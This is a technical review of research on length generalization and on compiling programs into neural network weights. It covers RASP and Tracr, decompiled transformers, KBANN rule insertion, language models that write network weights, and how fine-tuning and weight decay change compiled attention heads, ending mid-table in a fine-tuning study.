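*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) proposed the RASP-Generalization Conjecture, an earlier attempt to predict what transformers learn. It concerns length generalization, the ability to solve longer problems than those in the training data. According to the conjecture, a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy on short inputs is likely to generalize if a single transformer can solve the task at every length, if the solution can be written as a short program in the language RASP-L, and if no shorter program fits the training data but fails on longer inputs.

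RASP-L is a version of RASP that leaves out operations its designers expected to be hard to learn. Its variables hold small integers. A program can compare positions or move to the next or previous one, but can't do other arithmetic with them, such as halving a position to find the middle of the input.

The researchers wrote short RASP-L programs for four tasks and couldn't find any for three others. They then trained ordinary decoder-only transformers on all seven:

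| Task | Short RASP-L program | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Near-perfect up to length 150 after training on lengths up to 60 |
| Find the most frequent token | Yes | Median accuracy of 50% at length 60 after training only up to length 10 |
| Copy a string with no repeated tokens | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to length 40 |
| Sort a list | Yes | Strong at length 50 after training up to length 35 |
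| Copy a string made of two repeating tokens | No | Failed |
| Add two numbers | No | No better than chance with five or more extra tokens |
| Parity | No | No better than chance with five or more extra tokens |

This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers designed RASP-L to exclude programs that are hard to learn, and "no short program" partly means they couldn't think of one. They got stronger evidence by changing the format of the hard tasks. For 54 + 37, they gave the network "a 5 b 4 + a 3 b 7" and trained it to answer "b 1 a 9". The letters show which digits belong together, so the network doesn't have to calculate positions. Because the answer starts with the ones digit, each carry depends only on digits the network has already handled. With this format, addition has a short RASP-L program. Most networks trained on numbers of more than 40 digits then added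 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through all the digits.

For parity, the researchers had the network write down the running parity after each 1. The network follows the same steps as ALTA's program, but does one step per output token instead of one per layer. Most networks generalized perfectly to strings of length 50 once the training strings were longer than about 35. A developer who can change a task's format in this way has less need to compile the algorithm into the weights.

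The training data also mattered. Models trained on the counting task did not generalize at all when every training example had the same length. Addition with the digits in their usual order failed on long carries even with the letters, but it worked when the researchers chose training examples with a good mix of carry lengths. Choosing the training data carefully is therefore another alternative to a compiled prior for developers who control that data.

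### Reading programs out of trained transformers

The conjecture predicts only behaviour, so a network could sort longer lists correctly without containing anything like the RASP-L sorting program. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of trained transformers by converting them into programs, the reverse of what a compiler does. The programs are written in D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), which keeps the softmax so that it can describe what a real attention head does.

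Huang and colleagues' method splits the residual stream, which is a sum, into one term for each path that information about tokens or positions can take through the attention heads, and makes each term a separate variable. This gives a program that behaves exactly like the network, as long as a fixed linear operation can replace each layer normalization. The program is also enormous, with 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer network that has four heads per layer and was trained to find the most frequent character in a string.

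Next, they removed every part that had little effect on the output and replaced what they could with standard operations, such as selecting the keys that equal the query. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program agreed with the network on at least 90% of inputs. The program for finding the most frequent character needed only three lines. It averages the one-hot vectors of all the characters, which gives the frequency of each, and outputs the character with the highest frequency.

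The networks were small, with at most four layers, and each learned a single task. They trained on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and took tests on inputs of up to 150. The researchers recovered short programs only from networks that generalized to the longer inputs:

| | Generalized to longer inputs | Did not generalize |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | Recovered programs for all 8 | Recovered none for 3 |
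| Formal languages | Recovered programs for 9 of 14 | Recovered none for 3 |

The recovered programs include counting, sorting and several kinds of copying. The program for copying a string that has no repeats is an induction head, which was the first item Ray wanted to supply ready-made. The sorting program repeatedly finds the smallest number larger than the one it just wrote.

The researchers also recovered programs for nested brackets with a maximum depth of 2, 4 or 12. At each position, the network had to predict which symbols could come next. For depth 4, the recovered program computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start tokens by averaging over the input. It allows a closing bracket only if there have been more opening than closing ones, another opening bracket only if the depth is below 4, and the end of the string only if the two totals match. The share of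 start tokens is 1 divided by the length, so it serves as the unit for measuring depth, much as Tracr uses the start token in counting.

This network would reject `)(` at the first symbol, even though nobody compiled a depth counter into it. But its training data included the correct answer at every position, which made it much better than the five labelled strings in the earlier bracket example. A compiled counter would be redundant with data this rich, though it might still help when the labels show only whether each complete string is balanced.

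The method's failures are hard to interpret because a network may contain a short program that the method can't extract. For five of the languages, the networks generalized to longer inputs but yielded no program. The method failed on the network for brackets of depth 3 because it couldn't replace the layer normalization with a linear operation, although it succeeded with depths 2, 4 and 12. The successes are more informative, and they suggest that a library of compiled routines should leave out most of the simple operations in the RASP literature unless the developer needs them in a known place.

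### Training a network that converts to code

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, sought readable networks in a different way, by restricting training to networks that correspond to programs. Each variable has its own directions in the residual stream, as in Tracr. Each ordinary attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, and attends to exactly one position. Each feed-forward layer is a lookup table with a limited number of inputs.

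These are yes-or-no choices, but gradient descent can only make gradual changes, so Friedman and colleagues trained a probability for each choice and made the choices more definite as training went on. At the end, they kept the most probable option for each choice and converted the network to an equivalent Python program.

On seven tasks from the original RASP paper, with inputs of at most 8 tokens (16 for the two bracket tasks), the best programs were mostly accurate:

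| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count how often each token occurs | 100% |
| Sort | 99.83% |
| Reverse | 99.79% |
| Brackets of one type | 99.30% |
| Brackets of two types | 99.09% |
| Count the tokens that share a frequency | 98.40% |
| List the tokens by frequency | 75.69% |

Standard transformers did better on most of these tasks, and the difference grew with longer inputs and larger vocabularies, reaching more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. But the restrictions didn't always reduce accuracy. At finding names of people, places and organisations in news articles, the best program had an F1 score (which combines missed names and false alarms) of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer.

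The learned programs were also less elegant than those people write. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav's sorting program needs two layers with one head each, while the best learned one had three layers with eight heads each. Friedman and colleagues examined a smaller learned sorting program, which was still about 300 lines of Python. One of its heads attends to a 1 when filling early positions and to a 4 when filling later ones. This is a decent guess for short lists of small numbers, but it isn't a sorting algorithm.

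Friedman and colleagues concluded that the main problem was the search for a program. For many of the tasks, a person can write a perfectly accurate program within the same restrictions, but training doesn't find it. Starting the search from that program would be an obvious way to use a compiled prior.

### Language models that write weights

Until recently, compiling a program into weights required a person who could write it in a language like RASP. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can write the weights of small networks itself, without training them, a method the paper calls weight-space programming. In one experiment, Astra was given the rules and source code of miniature Atari games and wrote networks to play them. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication study, lists the original scores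 as 517.4 on Breakout, 53.1 on Seaquest and 53.2 on Asterix. All three beat networks trained for 100 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The result has been replicated, but the comparison with PPO probably makes Astra look better than it should. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) got scores of 514, 550 and 307 on Breakout in three attempts. Astra did equally well on mirrored and upside-down versions they invented, so it wasn't recalling a network from its training data. However, they note that other researchers have reported about 679 for a well-tuned PPO network on Breakout, although the scoring may differ.

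Astra appears to plan a strategy as a set of rules and then build them out of on/off switches. In the original Breakout network, the first layer works out where the ball will land relative to the paddle, and the second moves the paddle there. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero, only 6 of the 32 units in the first layer do anything, and the largest weights are around 1,000. In a network trained with PPO, nearly all the weights are nonzero and their median size is 0.08. Goworek and colleagues asked two language models to translate one of Astra's Breakout networks back into Python by reading its weights, without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

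Ordinary programs still play better than the networks. Astra's networks scored half to two-thirds as much as the Python programs it wrote for the same games. The difference was far larger with older models. Claude Opus 5, for example, scored 580 on Breakout with a program and about 31 with a network.

Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, ran a larger comparison on 20 families of unpublished puzzle games. The language models could read each game's source code, but not the levels used for testing. They wrote either Python programs, weights for a fixed network with 57,289 parameters, or complete networks of their own design. They could revise their work up to three times after seeing how it did on practice levels. The four strongest models solved these percentages of the test episodes:

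| Model | Fixed network | Network of its own design | Python program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 56 | 90 | 100 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 43 | 84 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36 | 68 | 97 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 33 | 74 | 98 |

The networks that the models designed themselves are effectively programs. On average, 93% of their parameters are exactly zero, and 90% of the others are small whole numbers or powers of two. For example, they compute a logical AND by multiplying two values. Some of their disadvantage comes from limits on loops and size. When Lehmann had the models write Python under similar limits, the programs solved 91% of episodes, compared with 79% for the networks.

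Lehmann also tried to learn the same games by training. After training on the practice levels, the fixed network solved at most 11% of the test episodes, but the comparison isn't fair because the language models had read the rules and the trained networks had seen only examples. For a better test of what training can find, Lehmann trained Astra's own network designs from random weights. They solved 1% of the test episodes, compared with 89% when they used Astra's weights. Many of these designs gave gradient descent no signal at the start, so the low score may reflect the difficulty of training networks built from switches more than the difficulty of the games.

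The written weights were a poor starting point for reinforcement learning too. Standard PPO reduced their success rate in the fixed network from 50% to 1%. Even random noise a ten-millionth of the typical weight size removed much of that success, mainly by disturbing the exact zeros.

The game networks aren't transformers, but in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had language models write small transformers. The models weren't allowed to use training, but they revised the weights about 40 times per run and saw their accuracy after each attempt. On 13 algorithmic tasks, including multiplication, sorting and edit distance, every network from Claude Opus 5.5 had 100% accuracy on new examples. The smallest networks with perfect accuracy on the practice examples had a median of 166 parameters.

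Most of these networks carry out well-known algorithms. To find the greatest common divisor of A and B, one network repeatedly replaces the pair with |A − B| and the smaller of the two. Starting from 12 and 8, this gives (4, 8), (4, 4), (0, 4) and finally (4, 0), so the answer is 4. A block of three ReLU units does one step, and the network repeats the step 1,000 times.

Language tasks have no such algorithm to copy, and neither does recognising handwritten digits. On digits, the networks Astra wrote for Goworek and colleagues were right about 50% of the time, compared with 97% for a trained network. In the experiments by Mehta and colleagues, the best network for deciding whether a text is positive or negative used 1,515 handwritten word patterns and a rule that reverses positive words after a negation. It did much better than a baseline of always giving the most common answer, but the networks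 for recognising paraphrases did worse than that baseline.

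## Earlier and learned ways of turning rules into starting weights

In Lehmann's puzzle games, reinforcement learning destroyed most of what the written weights could do. Training on labelled examples has often worked better. In the early 1990s, researchers were already starting small networks from written rules, adding a little random noise and training them this way. Ray and MadHatter later discussed the same experiment for transformers.

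### Turning a rule into a unit

Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, describe KBANN, a method that converts if-then rules into a feed-forward network. Each conclusion in the rules gets one unit. The unit adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts a threshold, and applies the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) to the result, z. The output is close to 1 when z is well above zero and close to 0 when z is well below it.

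Suppose the rule is that A holds if B, C and D are true and E is false. KBANN gives each condition that must be true a weight of w and each condition that must be false a weight of −w. The threshold is (P − 1/2)w, where P is the number of conditions that must be true. Towell and Shavlik usually set w to 4, so the threshold here is 10:

| Inputs | Weighted sum | After subtracting 10 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
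| B, C and D true, E false | 12 | 2 | 0.88 |
| B and C true, D and E false | 8 | −2 | 0.12 |
| All four true | 8 | −2 | 0.12 |

If several rules lead to the same conclusion, each rule with more than one condition gets its own unit. Another unit combines the rules with weights of w and a threshold of w/2, so any one rule is enough to activate it.

These units are much softer than Tracr's attention heads. At an output of 0.88, the logistic function has a slope of 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.105, which is 42% of its maximum. Gradient descent can therefore still change the rule, whereas Tracr's multiplier of 100 leaves almost no slope.

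KBANN also adds inputs that the rules don't mention and zero-weight connections between neighbouring layers, so that the network can learn things the rules leave out. Finally, it adds a random number to every weight, too small to affect the network's answers before training.

A network built this way gives confident answers from the start, even when they are wrong. With squared error, then the usual error measure, the gradient at an output a includes the factor a(1 − a), so a confidently wrong output gets almost no correction. Towell and Shavlik used cross-entropy instead, which cancels that factor. They also proposed a penalty for moving away from the rules, λ times the sum of d²/(1 + d²), where d is how far each weight has moved. No single weight can add more than λ, so the penalty should allow a few large changes more readily than many moderate ones. They did not use this penalty in the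 experiments described here.

### Finding promoters in DNA

The main test was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that come before genes, from a sequence of 57 DNA letters. A colleague had taken 14 rules from the biological literature. The rules required a promoter to have two sites where an enzyme attaches to the DNA, plus a third pattern, called the conformation, related to the twist of the DNA. The data were 53 promoters and 53 other sequences. The rules were so strict that they rejected all 106, so they were no more accurate than guessing.

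Training greatly improved on this. Vidal's lecture slides, *Combining Inductive and Analytical Learning*, list 4 errors in 106 for KBANN and 8 for an ordinary network with random starting weights. In their main comparison, Towell and Shavlik counted an example as an error only if most of eleven runs got it wrong, which lowered the totals. In a test with 80 training examples, KBANN's error rate was 7.5%.

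The rules helped most when there were few training examples. KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points below the ordinary network's on small training sets, and about four points below it on the largest. KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within five points of its final error rate, while the ordinary network needed more than 50.

A second task, with 3,190 examples, was to find splice junctions, the places where a cell cuts out DNA that it doesn't use to make a protein. KBANN again did much better than an ordinary network when trained on few examples, but with the largest training set its error rate was two percentage points higher. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the splice-junction rules contained too little information, or that they kept the network from learning a very different solution. If the second explanation is right, the rules would hinder learning once the data were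 good enough to do without them.

Towell and Shavlik tested whether the wiring alone explained the advantage by building networks with the same wiring as KBANN but random weights between −0.5 and 0.5. These networks did worse than KBANN and no better than an ordinary network, so the wiring alone wasn't enough. The test is close to the scrambled-weights control for a compiled prior, but the random weights were much smaller than the weight of 4 KBANN used for its rules, so it doesn't fully separate the effect of the rules from the effect of weight size.

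Part of the benefit came from focusing on the DNA positions mentioned in the rules. An ordinary network did better when most of its connections went to those positions, although it still didn't match KBANN.

### Starting from wrong rules

Towell and Shavlik also damaged the promoter rules on purpose before training:

| Damage | Result after training |
|---|---|
| Reversed conditions | Worse than an ordinary network once 30% were reversed |
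| Added irrelevant conditions | Still better than an ordinary network with one added for every two originals |
| Deleted rules | Still better with up to 10% deleted |
| Added random rules | Little effect |

The last result is weak evidence because a random rule with four conditions matches only one sequence in 256 and may never have applied. The other results suggest that a network can learn to ignore an irrelevant condition much more easily than it can learn to reverse a false one.

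A year earlier, Towell and Shavlik (1993) ran a harder test in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, using artificial problems with known answers. The networks had to classify imaginary figures by six features, such as head shape and jacket colour. In the first problem, a figure belongs to the class if its jacket is red or its head and body have the same shape. In the second, it belongs if it has exactly two of six listed properties.

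Towell and Shavlik started the networks from damaged versions of the correct rules. Training repaired all five damaged versions of the first rule set. For the second, 7 of the 15 damaged versions left the network unable to fit even its training examples. Replacing one necessary condition with an irrelevant one was enough to cause this. An ordinary network with random weights could learn the same problem reliably from 47% of the possible cases, so these wrong rules were worse than no rules. The network got stuck in a local minimum, where any small change to the weights makes the error worse, although the researchers had hoped that a network with bad rules would behave like one with no rules.

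### What training did to the promoter rules

The 1993 paper also makes an early attempt to check what remains of written rules after training. Its method groups similar weights going into each unit and replaces each group with its average. It then removes the groups that don't matter, readjusts the thresholds, and writes out rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions". To decide whether a group matters, it sets the group's input to zero on every training example and checks whether this ever switches the unit on or off. This tests dependence one unit at a time and doesn't measure the effect on the final answer.

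For promoters, the extracted rules agreed with the network on 99% of the training examples and were about as accurate as the network on new ones. They still described the two attachment sites but no longer required every letter to match. The conformation rules had disappeared. The method assumes each unit still represents the concept it was originally named after. Towell and Shavlik write that the meanings were usually stable in the networks they examined, but they give no measurements.

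Lowering a KBANN unit's threshold is enough to loosen its rule. With N conditions of weight w, a threshold of (M − 1/2)w lets any M of them satisfy the rule. For example, with w = 4, a unit for a six-letter pattern starts with a threshold of 22, and lowering it to 14 lets any four matching letters satisfy the rule.

Such a simple change doesn't require a neural network. Ortega, in *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory*, dropped the conformation rules by hand and allowed the same number of mismatched letters in every remaining pattern:

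| Mismatches allowed | Accuracy on the 106 sequences |
|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8% |
| 1 | 73.6% |
| 2 | 93.4% |
| 3 | 84.9% |
| 4 | 58.5% |

The 93.4% figure isn't a fair test score, because Ortega got the idea for both changes partly from the earlier learning experiments and the table uses all the sequences. But Ortega also ran a version that chose the number of mismatches from training examples, then tested it on other sequences. Its accuracy was 88.7% with 10 training examples and 92.5% with 85. KBANN's accuracy with 80 examples was also 92.5% (a 7.5% error rate).

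So in this method's best-known success, training may have had to do little more than drop one group of rules and relax the others. Such limited changes would help keep the written rules recognisable. But they also make the promoter task poor evidence that gradient descent can repair rules with more serious mistakes, and the artificial problems suggest that it often can't.

### Rules for reading sequences

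KBANN's rules can't contain loops, so they can't describe a process that repeats for every symbol of an input, as a finite automaton can. An automaton has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and symbol. Parity, for example, needs only two states, "even" and "odd". A 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 switches it.

The table can be written as one matrix per symbol. If (1, 0) stands for "even" and (0, 1) for "odd", the matrix for 0 is the identity matrix and the matrix for 1 swaps the two entries. On the input 1 0 1, the state goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), stays there, and returns to (1, 0), so the number of 1s is even. A recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and carries a vector from each step to the next, can use these matrices as starting weights. This gives it a parity algorithm that works at every length. The transformers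 in the ALTA experiments did not learn such an algorithm from answers alone.

Christian Omlin and C. Lee Giles inserted rules into recurrent networks in this way, with large weights for the known transitions and small random weights elsewhere. In *Rule Revision with Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996), they trained such networks on a randomly generated grammar, extracted an automaton from each trained network, and compared it with the inserted rules. The networks kept the correct rules and corrected the wrong ones. This comparison shows what happened to each rule, which a score on new examples would not, but it covers only a small artificial grammar.

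Jiang and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to ordinary text in *Cold-Start and Interpretability*. They converted regular expressions, the search patterns that programmers use to match text, into automata and then into trainable recurrent networks. A separate matrix for every word would require 25 million entries for 10,000 words and 50 states, so the researchers approximated the whole table with a few smaller matrices. The networks classified text better than earlier neural methods when there were few or no training examples, and were competitive with those methods when trained on full training sets. The researchers could often convert a trained network back into regular expressions.

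### Training a compiled program to run faster

*Adaptive Neural Compilation* (Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues, 2016) compiled complete programs with loops and memory. The programs were already correct, and training was meant to make them faster on a particular kind of input.

Their model is a simple computer with a memory, a few storage cells called registers, and a controller. Only the controller and the initial register values can be trained. The controller's weight matrices have one row for each line of the program. These rows determine which instruction the line carries out, which two registers it reads and which register it writes to. To make this trainable, they replaced every definite value and choice with a probability distribution. If a line is 93% "read" and 7% other instructions, the computer carries out all of them and mixes the results in those proportions.

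An exact copy of the program can't learn because the softmax slopes are almost zero, as in Tracr. Bunel and colleagues therefore started from a blurred copy, which in one program gave the correct instruction on each line a probability of 0.93 and the correct registers 0.96. The training objective penalised wrong answers, stopping before the answer was right, failing to stop in time, and every additional step.

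Five of the six tasks had some regularity in their inputs that a faster program could use. In one, the program had to find the kth item of a linked list, in which each item stores the memory address of the next. A general program has to follow the addresses one by one, but the items in the training data were always in order in memory, so the value was at address 2k + 2. In some runs, training replaced the loop with a few additions and subtractions that used this pattern.

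The table gives the average number of steps. The last column is the percentage of 100 runs that produced a faster program with correct answers on all the test inputs:

| Task | What made a faster program possible | Original | Learned | Best known to the researchers | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an array item | Always the same position | 6 | 4 | 4 | 37% |
| Swap two items | Always the same two positions | 10 | 6 | 6 | 27% |
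| Add 1 to every item | Fixed length, all items equal | 40 | 16 | 34 | 84% |
| Find the kth list item | Items in order in memory | 18 | 11 | 10 | 19% |
| Add two numbers | Original program added by counting | 20 | 9 | 6 | 12% |
| Sort an array | Only the beginning unsorted | 38 | 18 | 9.5 | 74% |

Each of the six tasks improved in some runs, but most runs failed on four of them, even with settings chosen by a search. The one program that beat the researchers' own program wrote partly to several memory cells at once, and its answers had only about 90% confidence.

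Even successful programs often contained useless instructions. The learned linked-list program had two lines that did nothing. Removing them would have meant moving the later lines up, which changes several rows of the weights at once. Gradient descent works in small steps, so it didn't find that change. Bunel and colleagues say that for more complex programs it found only solutions close to the starting point.

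Many of the trained controllers still put almost all the probability on one option per line, so the researchers could read them as code and see how the original algorithm had changed. In the linked-list example, training had replaced the general method with a program that gives wrong answers for a list stored in any other order. This specialization was the goal, but it is also the kind of risk described by the theorem in *ALTA*, because no training example required the general method.

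### Compilers that are themselves trained

All of these methods use fixed rules to turn a program into weights. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to do the conversion, which makes it less exact but allows the programs to be much less formal.

An early draft of *Learning to Compile Programs to Neural Networks* describes a small language model that reads a function in the programming language C and outputs starting weights for a tiny network that imitates it. The tiny network has one input, two hidden layers of four units each and two outputs, for a total of 38 weights and offsets. The researchers trained the compiler on 18,451 functions. They then used it on new ones, trained the resulting networks further on different amounts of data, and compared them with networks that started from random weights. These are the factors by which the compiler's networks reduced the error:

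| Share of the training examples used | 1,000 new functions | Four older benchmark programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.17 | 1.53 |
| 0.1% | 5.71 | 1.17 |
| 1% | 1.37 | 3.22 |
| 10% | 4.31 | 3.78 |
| 100% | 4.55 | 5.04 |
| Overall average | 5.51 | 2.56 |

The draft calls this data efficiency, although the figures compare errors for equal amounts of data. Results also varied a lot around the averages, and random weights did at least as well in about a quarter of cases.

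As a control, the researchers trained one tiny network on the examples from all the functions together, without any program text, and used its weights as the starting point for every new function. This starting point beat random weights only without further training. After further training, its errors averaged about 15 times those from random weights on the new functions and about four times on the benchmarks. The compiler's advantage therefore came from reading the particular program.

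Unlike the rules for DNA, these starting weights still helped when there was plenty of data. A likely reason is that a network with so few weights is hard to train from a random start, even when the examples leave little doubt about the right answer. If so, the compiler helps mainly by making a good solution easier for gradient descent to find, and less by acting as a prior.

In *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026), the program is an instruction in ordinary English, such as "Classify if this email requires immediate attention". A language model first rewrites the instruction clearly and adds some examples. A second model, the trained compiler, then produces an adapter, a set of small matrices whose products are added to the weights of another language model, which has 0.6 billion parameters and stays frozen. The compiler builds each adapter by mixing 64 shared sets of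 matrices in different proportions, so a new function can only be a new mixture of those sets.

The researchers trained the compiler on 10 million examples generated by GPT-5.2 and tested it on instructions it had not seen:

| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| The 0.6-billion-parameter model with the instruction in its prompt | 9.8% |
| The same model with one adapter trained for all instructions | 52.1% |
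| The same model with all its weights fine-tuned | 58.4% |
| The same model with a compiled adapter for each instruction | 73.8% |
| A model with 32 billion parameters and the instruction in its prompt | 68.7% |

*Compile by Training* (Deng, Nie and Shieber, 2026) uses the compiled weights as a starting point for training rather than as the finished program. Two larger language models write about 2,400 examples of what the instruction asks for, and the system trains the adapter on them for 100 steps. On instructions for which the original compiler had produced no exact matches, the share of answers that another language model judged correct rose from 22.4% to 83.6%, while the time to compile a function rose from 3.5 to 50.9 seconds.

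This shows that further training can repair a bad adapter, but it doesn't show that the compiled starting point helped. Deng and colleagues don't report training a blank adapter on the same examples, and they chose instructions on which the starting point had done badly. The 2,400 examples may account for nearly all of the improvement.

It is also much harder to tell what training keeps from a compiled adapter than from a KBANN network. Towell and Shavlik could read the rules for an attachment site and see that one now required any three of five letters. No known part of an adapter corresponds to "requires immediate attention", so researchers cannot look in the weights to see whether training kept that rule. The tests of these learned compilers measure only whether the outputs are right.

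## What further training does to a compiled transformer

A compiled transformer is much easier to inspect after training than one of these adapters, because each direction in its residual stream has a name before training starts. However, it is awkward to train, mainly because of Tracr's attention multiplier of 100.

### Why sharp attention hardly learns

Take an attention head that divides its attention between just two tokens. If their scores are s₁ and s₂, and D is the gap s₁ − s₂, softmax gives the first token a share of

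p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᴰ)

This is the logistic function, or sigmoid, that KBANN used for its units. If the tokens' values are the numbers v₁ and v₂, the head's output is

o = p·v₁ + (1 − p)·v₂ = v₂ + p(v₁ − v₂)

The slope of p with respect to D is p(1 − p), so by the chain rule the gradient of the error L is

dL/dD = dL/do × (v₁ − v₂) × p(1 − p)

The first factor is how much the error depends on the head's output, and the second is how much the two values differ. The third depends only on the gap, and for large gaps it is almost exactly e⁻ᴰ:

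| Gap D | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.105 |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

Suppose the error would fall if the head paid more attention to the second token. If gradient descent could adjust D directly, with a learning rate of 0.01 and the other two factors equal to 1, its first step would reduce a gap of 2 by about 0.001. Reducing a gap of 100 by just 1 would take more than 10⁴⁵ steps, and each step would be too small to register in ordinary computer arithmetic. In a real head, D comes from query weights multiplied by key weights, so each weight's gradient is also multiplied by the size of the other. This might make the gradient 10 or 100 times larger, which makes no practical difference.

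So the loss can hardly damage or correct a compiled selection. The same tiny factor scales the gradient for any earlier layer that affects the head only through this gap. But the gradient for v₁ is p × dL/do, and p is close to 1, so training can change what the head copies, and what later layers do with it, at normal speed. It can also change how the head divides its attention among tokens with equal scores.

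Further training can leave trained attention unchanged in the same way. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that when a model is trained one layer at a time, the gradients on already trained layers are exponentially small. After rounding, the weights in those layers don't change at all. The disadvantage, described in *Attention Saturation and Gradient Suppression at Inflection Layers* (2025), is that very sharp attention leaves alternative patterns with almost no gradient when a model has to adapt to a new task.

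### Weight decay

Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step whether or not this reduces the error. AdamW, a common version of gradient descent, multiplies each weight by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the decay setting. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, the multiplier is 0.9999.

Query weights and key weights both shrink, so the gap between two scores shrinks by 0.9999² per step. If nothing else changes, the gap after n steps is

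D = 100 × 0.9999²ⁿ ≈ 100 × e^(−0.0002n)

It falls to 10 when n = ln(10)/0.0002, or about 11,500 steps, and to 2 after about 19,600. If the developer stored the combined matrix W_QK instead of two separate ones, both would take twice as many steps. Pretraining a language model often takes far more steps than that.

The output changes much later than the weights. At the "a" in x a c x, where the correct output is 0.5, the fraction program still gives 0.498 at a gap of 10 and gives 0.43 at a gap of 2. By then the gradient is large enough to counter further shrinking, so a selection needed to fit the training data should settle at some smaller gap and keep working.

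Further training doesn't preserve a selection that the data don't need. If every training input has three tokens, the rows of the attention table for later positions get no gradient and shrink toward zero, although the program needs them for longer inputs. The theorem in *ALTA* describes the same risk.

AdamW may start to change a compiled head somewhat earlier than these figures suggest. It divides each gradient by its typical recent size, so even a very small gradient can produce a normal step if it isn't much smaller than a constant usually set to 10⁻⁸. If the other factors are close to 1, the gradient rises to that level once the gap has shrunk to about 18, which would take about 8,500 steps with weight decay alone.

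### Freezing, softening and adding noise

A developer can preserve a compiled component by freezing its weights, which stops both gradient updates and weight decay. The component then computes the same function, but its inputs can still change. In the fraction program, the averaging head reads the `is_x` direction. If an unfrozen earlier layer learns to write a 1 there for "c" as well, the frozen head will compute the combined fraction of x's and c's.

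A frozen component can also make it harder to train the layers before it, because their gradients have to pass through it. *Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries* (2024) attached differentiable compiled programs to a language model. This helped with fine-tuning to some extent, but less so for programs that needed more sequential steps.

Softening means compiling with a smaller multiplier. Reducing it from 100 to 10 adds an error of only 0.002 to the fraction program's output at the "a" and makes the slope about 10³⁹ times larger, which seems a very good trade. Reducing it to 2 makes the head easy to train but raises the error to 0.07. The KBANN networks and Bunel and colleagues' blurred programs also started out soft to make training easier. However, training can also easily remove what was compiled into a soft head. Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers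 Logical*, found that training tended to erase patterns set through the query and key weights.

Adding random noise of around 0.001 gives the all-zero layers a gradient, but it hardly affects a gap of 100 between attention scores, so the attention stays as sharp as before. Networks vary a lot in how much noise they can tolerate. In Lehmann's game networks, noise thousands of times smaller relative to the weights did serious damage.

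One result suggests that a solution can remain stable after unfreezing. *A phase transition between positional and semantic learning in a solvable model* (2024) found attention based on position and attention based on meaning by training from special starting weights with some parameters frozen. The researchers then added noise of scale 0.001, unfroze everything and trained for another 100 passes through the data. The error fell a little further, the weights moved only slightly, and each model kept its kind of attention. But these solutions already fitted the task, so further training had little to correct. A compiled component is usually trained on a task that its program doesn't fully solve.

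Larger amounts of noise can remove the benefit of good starting weights. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) tested this on weights learned from simple generated data, and adding more noise before fine-tuning made the weights less helpful. Scrambling the weights within each layer also removed much of the benefit on two of the tasks, so it didn't come from the sizes of the weights alone on those tasks.

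None of these methods makes the rest of the network use the component. Suppose a frozen component computes a count c, and the last layer outputs y = u·c + r, where u is a trainable weight and r comes from the rest of the network. With squared error, the gradient for u is proportional to (y − target) × c, so it grows with the error. Training can therefore reduce u to zero, so that the output depends on r alone, or keep u and learn an r that corrects or cancels the count. The frozen component stays intact in both cases.

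### From counting one letter to counting another

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues used Tracr to compile a transformer that counts the a's in a string of letters, then fine-tuned it to count the b's.

The compiled program marks each "a" with 1 and every other letter with 0. Each position then selects the letters whose mark equals its own index, so the position with index 1 selects all the a's, and `selector_width` counts them. The network has three blocks, each with one attention head and a feed-forward layer. Jain and colleagues trained it for 10,000 steps using ordinary gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Because compiled weights are so sparse, training was prone to gradient spikes, so they first added a little noise, of scale 0.001, which didn't reduce the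 model's accuracy.

They also planted a shortcut in some of the training strings by making the number of b's exceed the number of a's by a fixed amount. On those strings, a network could get the right answer by keeping its old count and adding a constant. The table gives the accuracy at counting b's on test strings where this shortcut fails, depending on how many of the training strings contained it:

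| Learning rate | No training strings | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | 98.8% | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| 0.001 | 27.2% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| 0.0001 | 28.7% | 5.6% | 0.2% |

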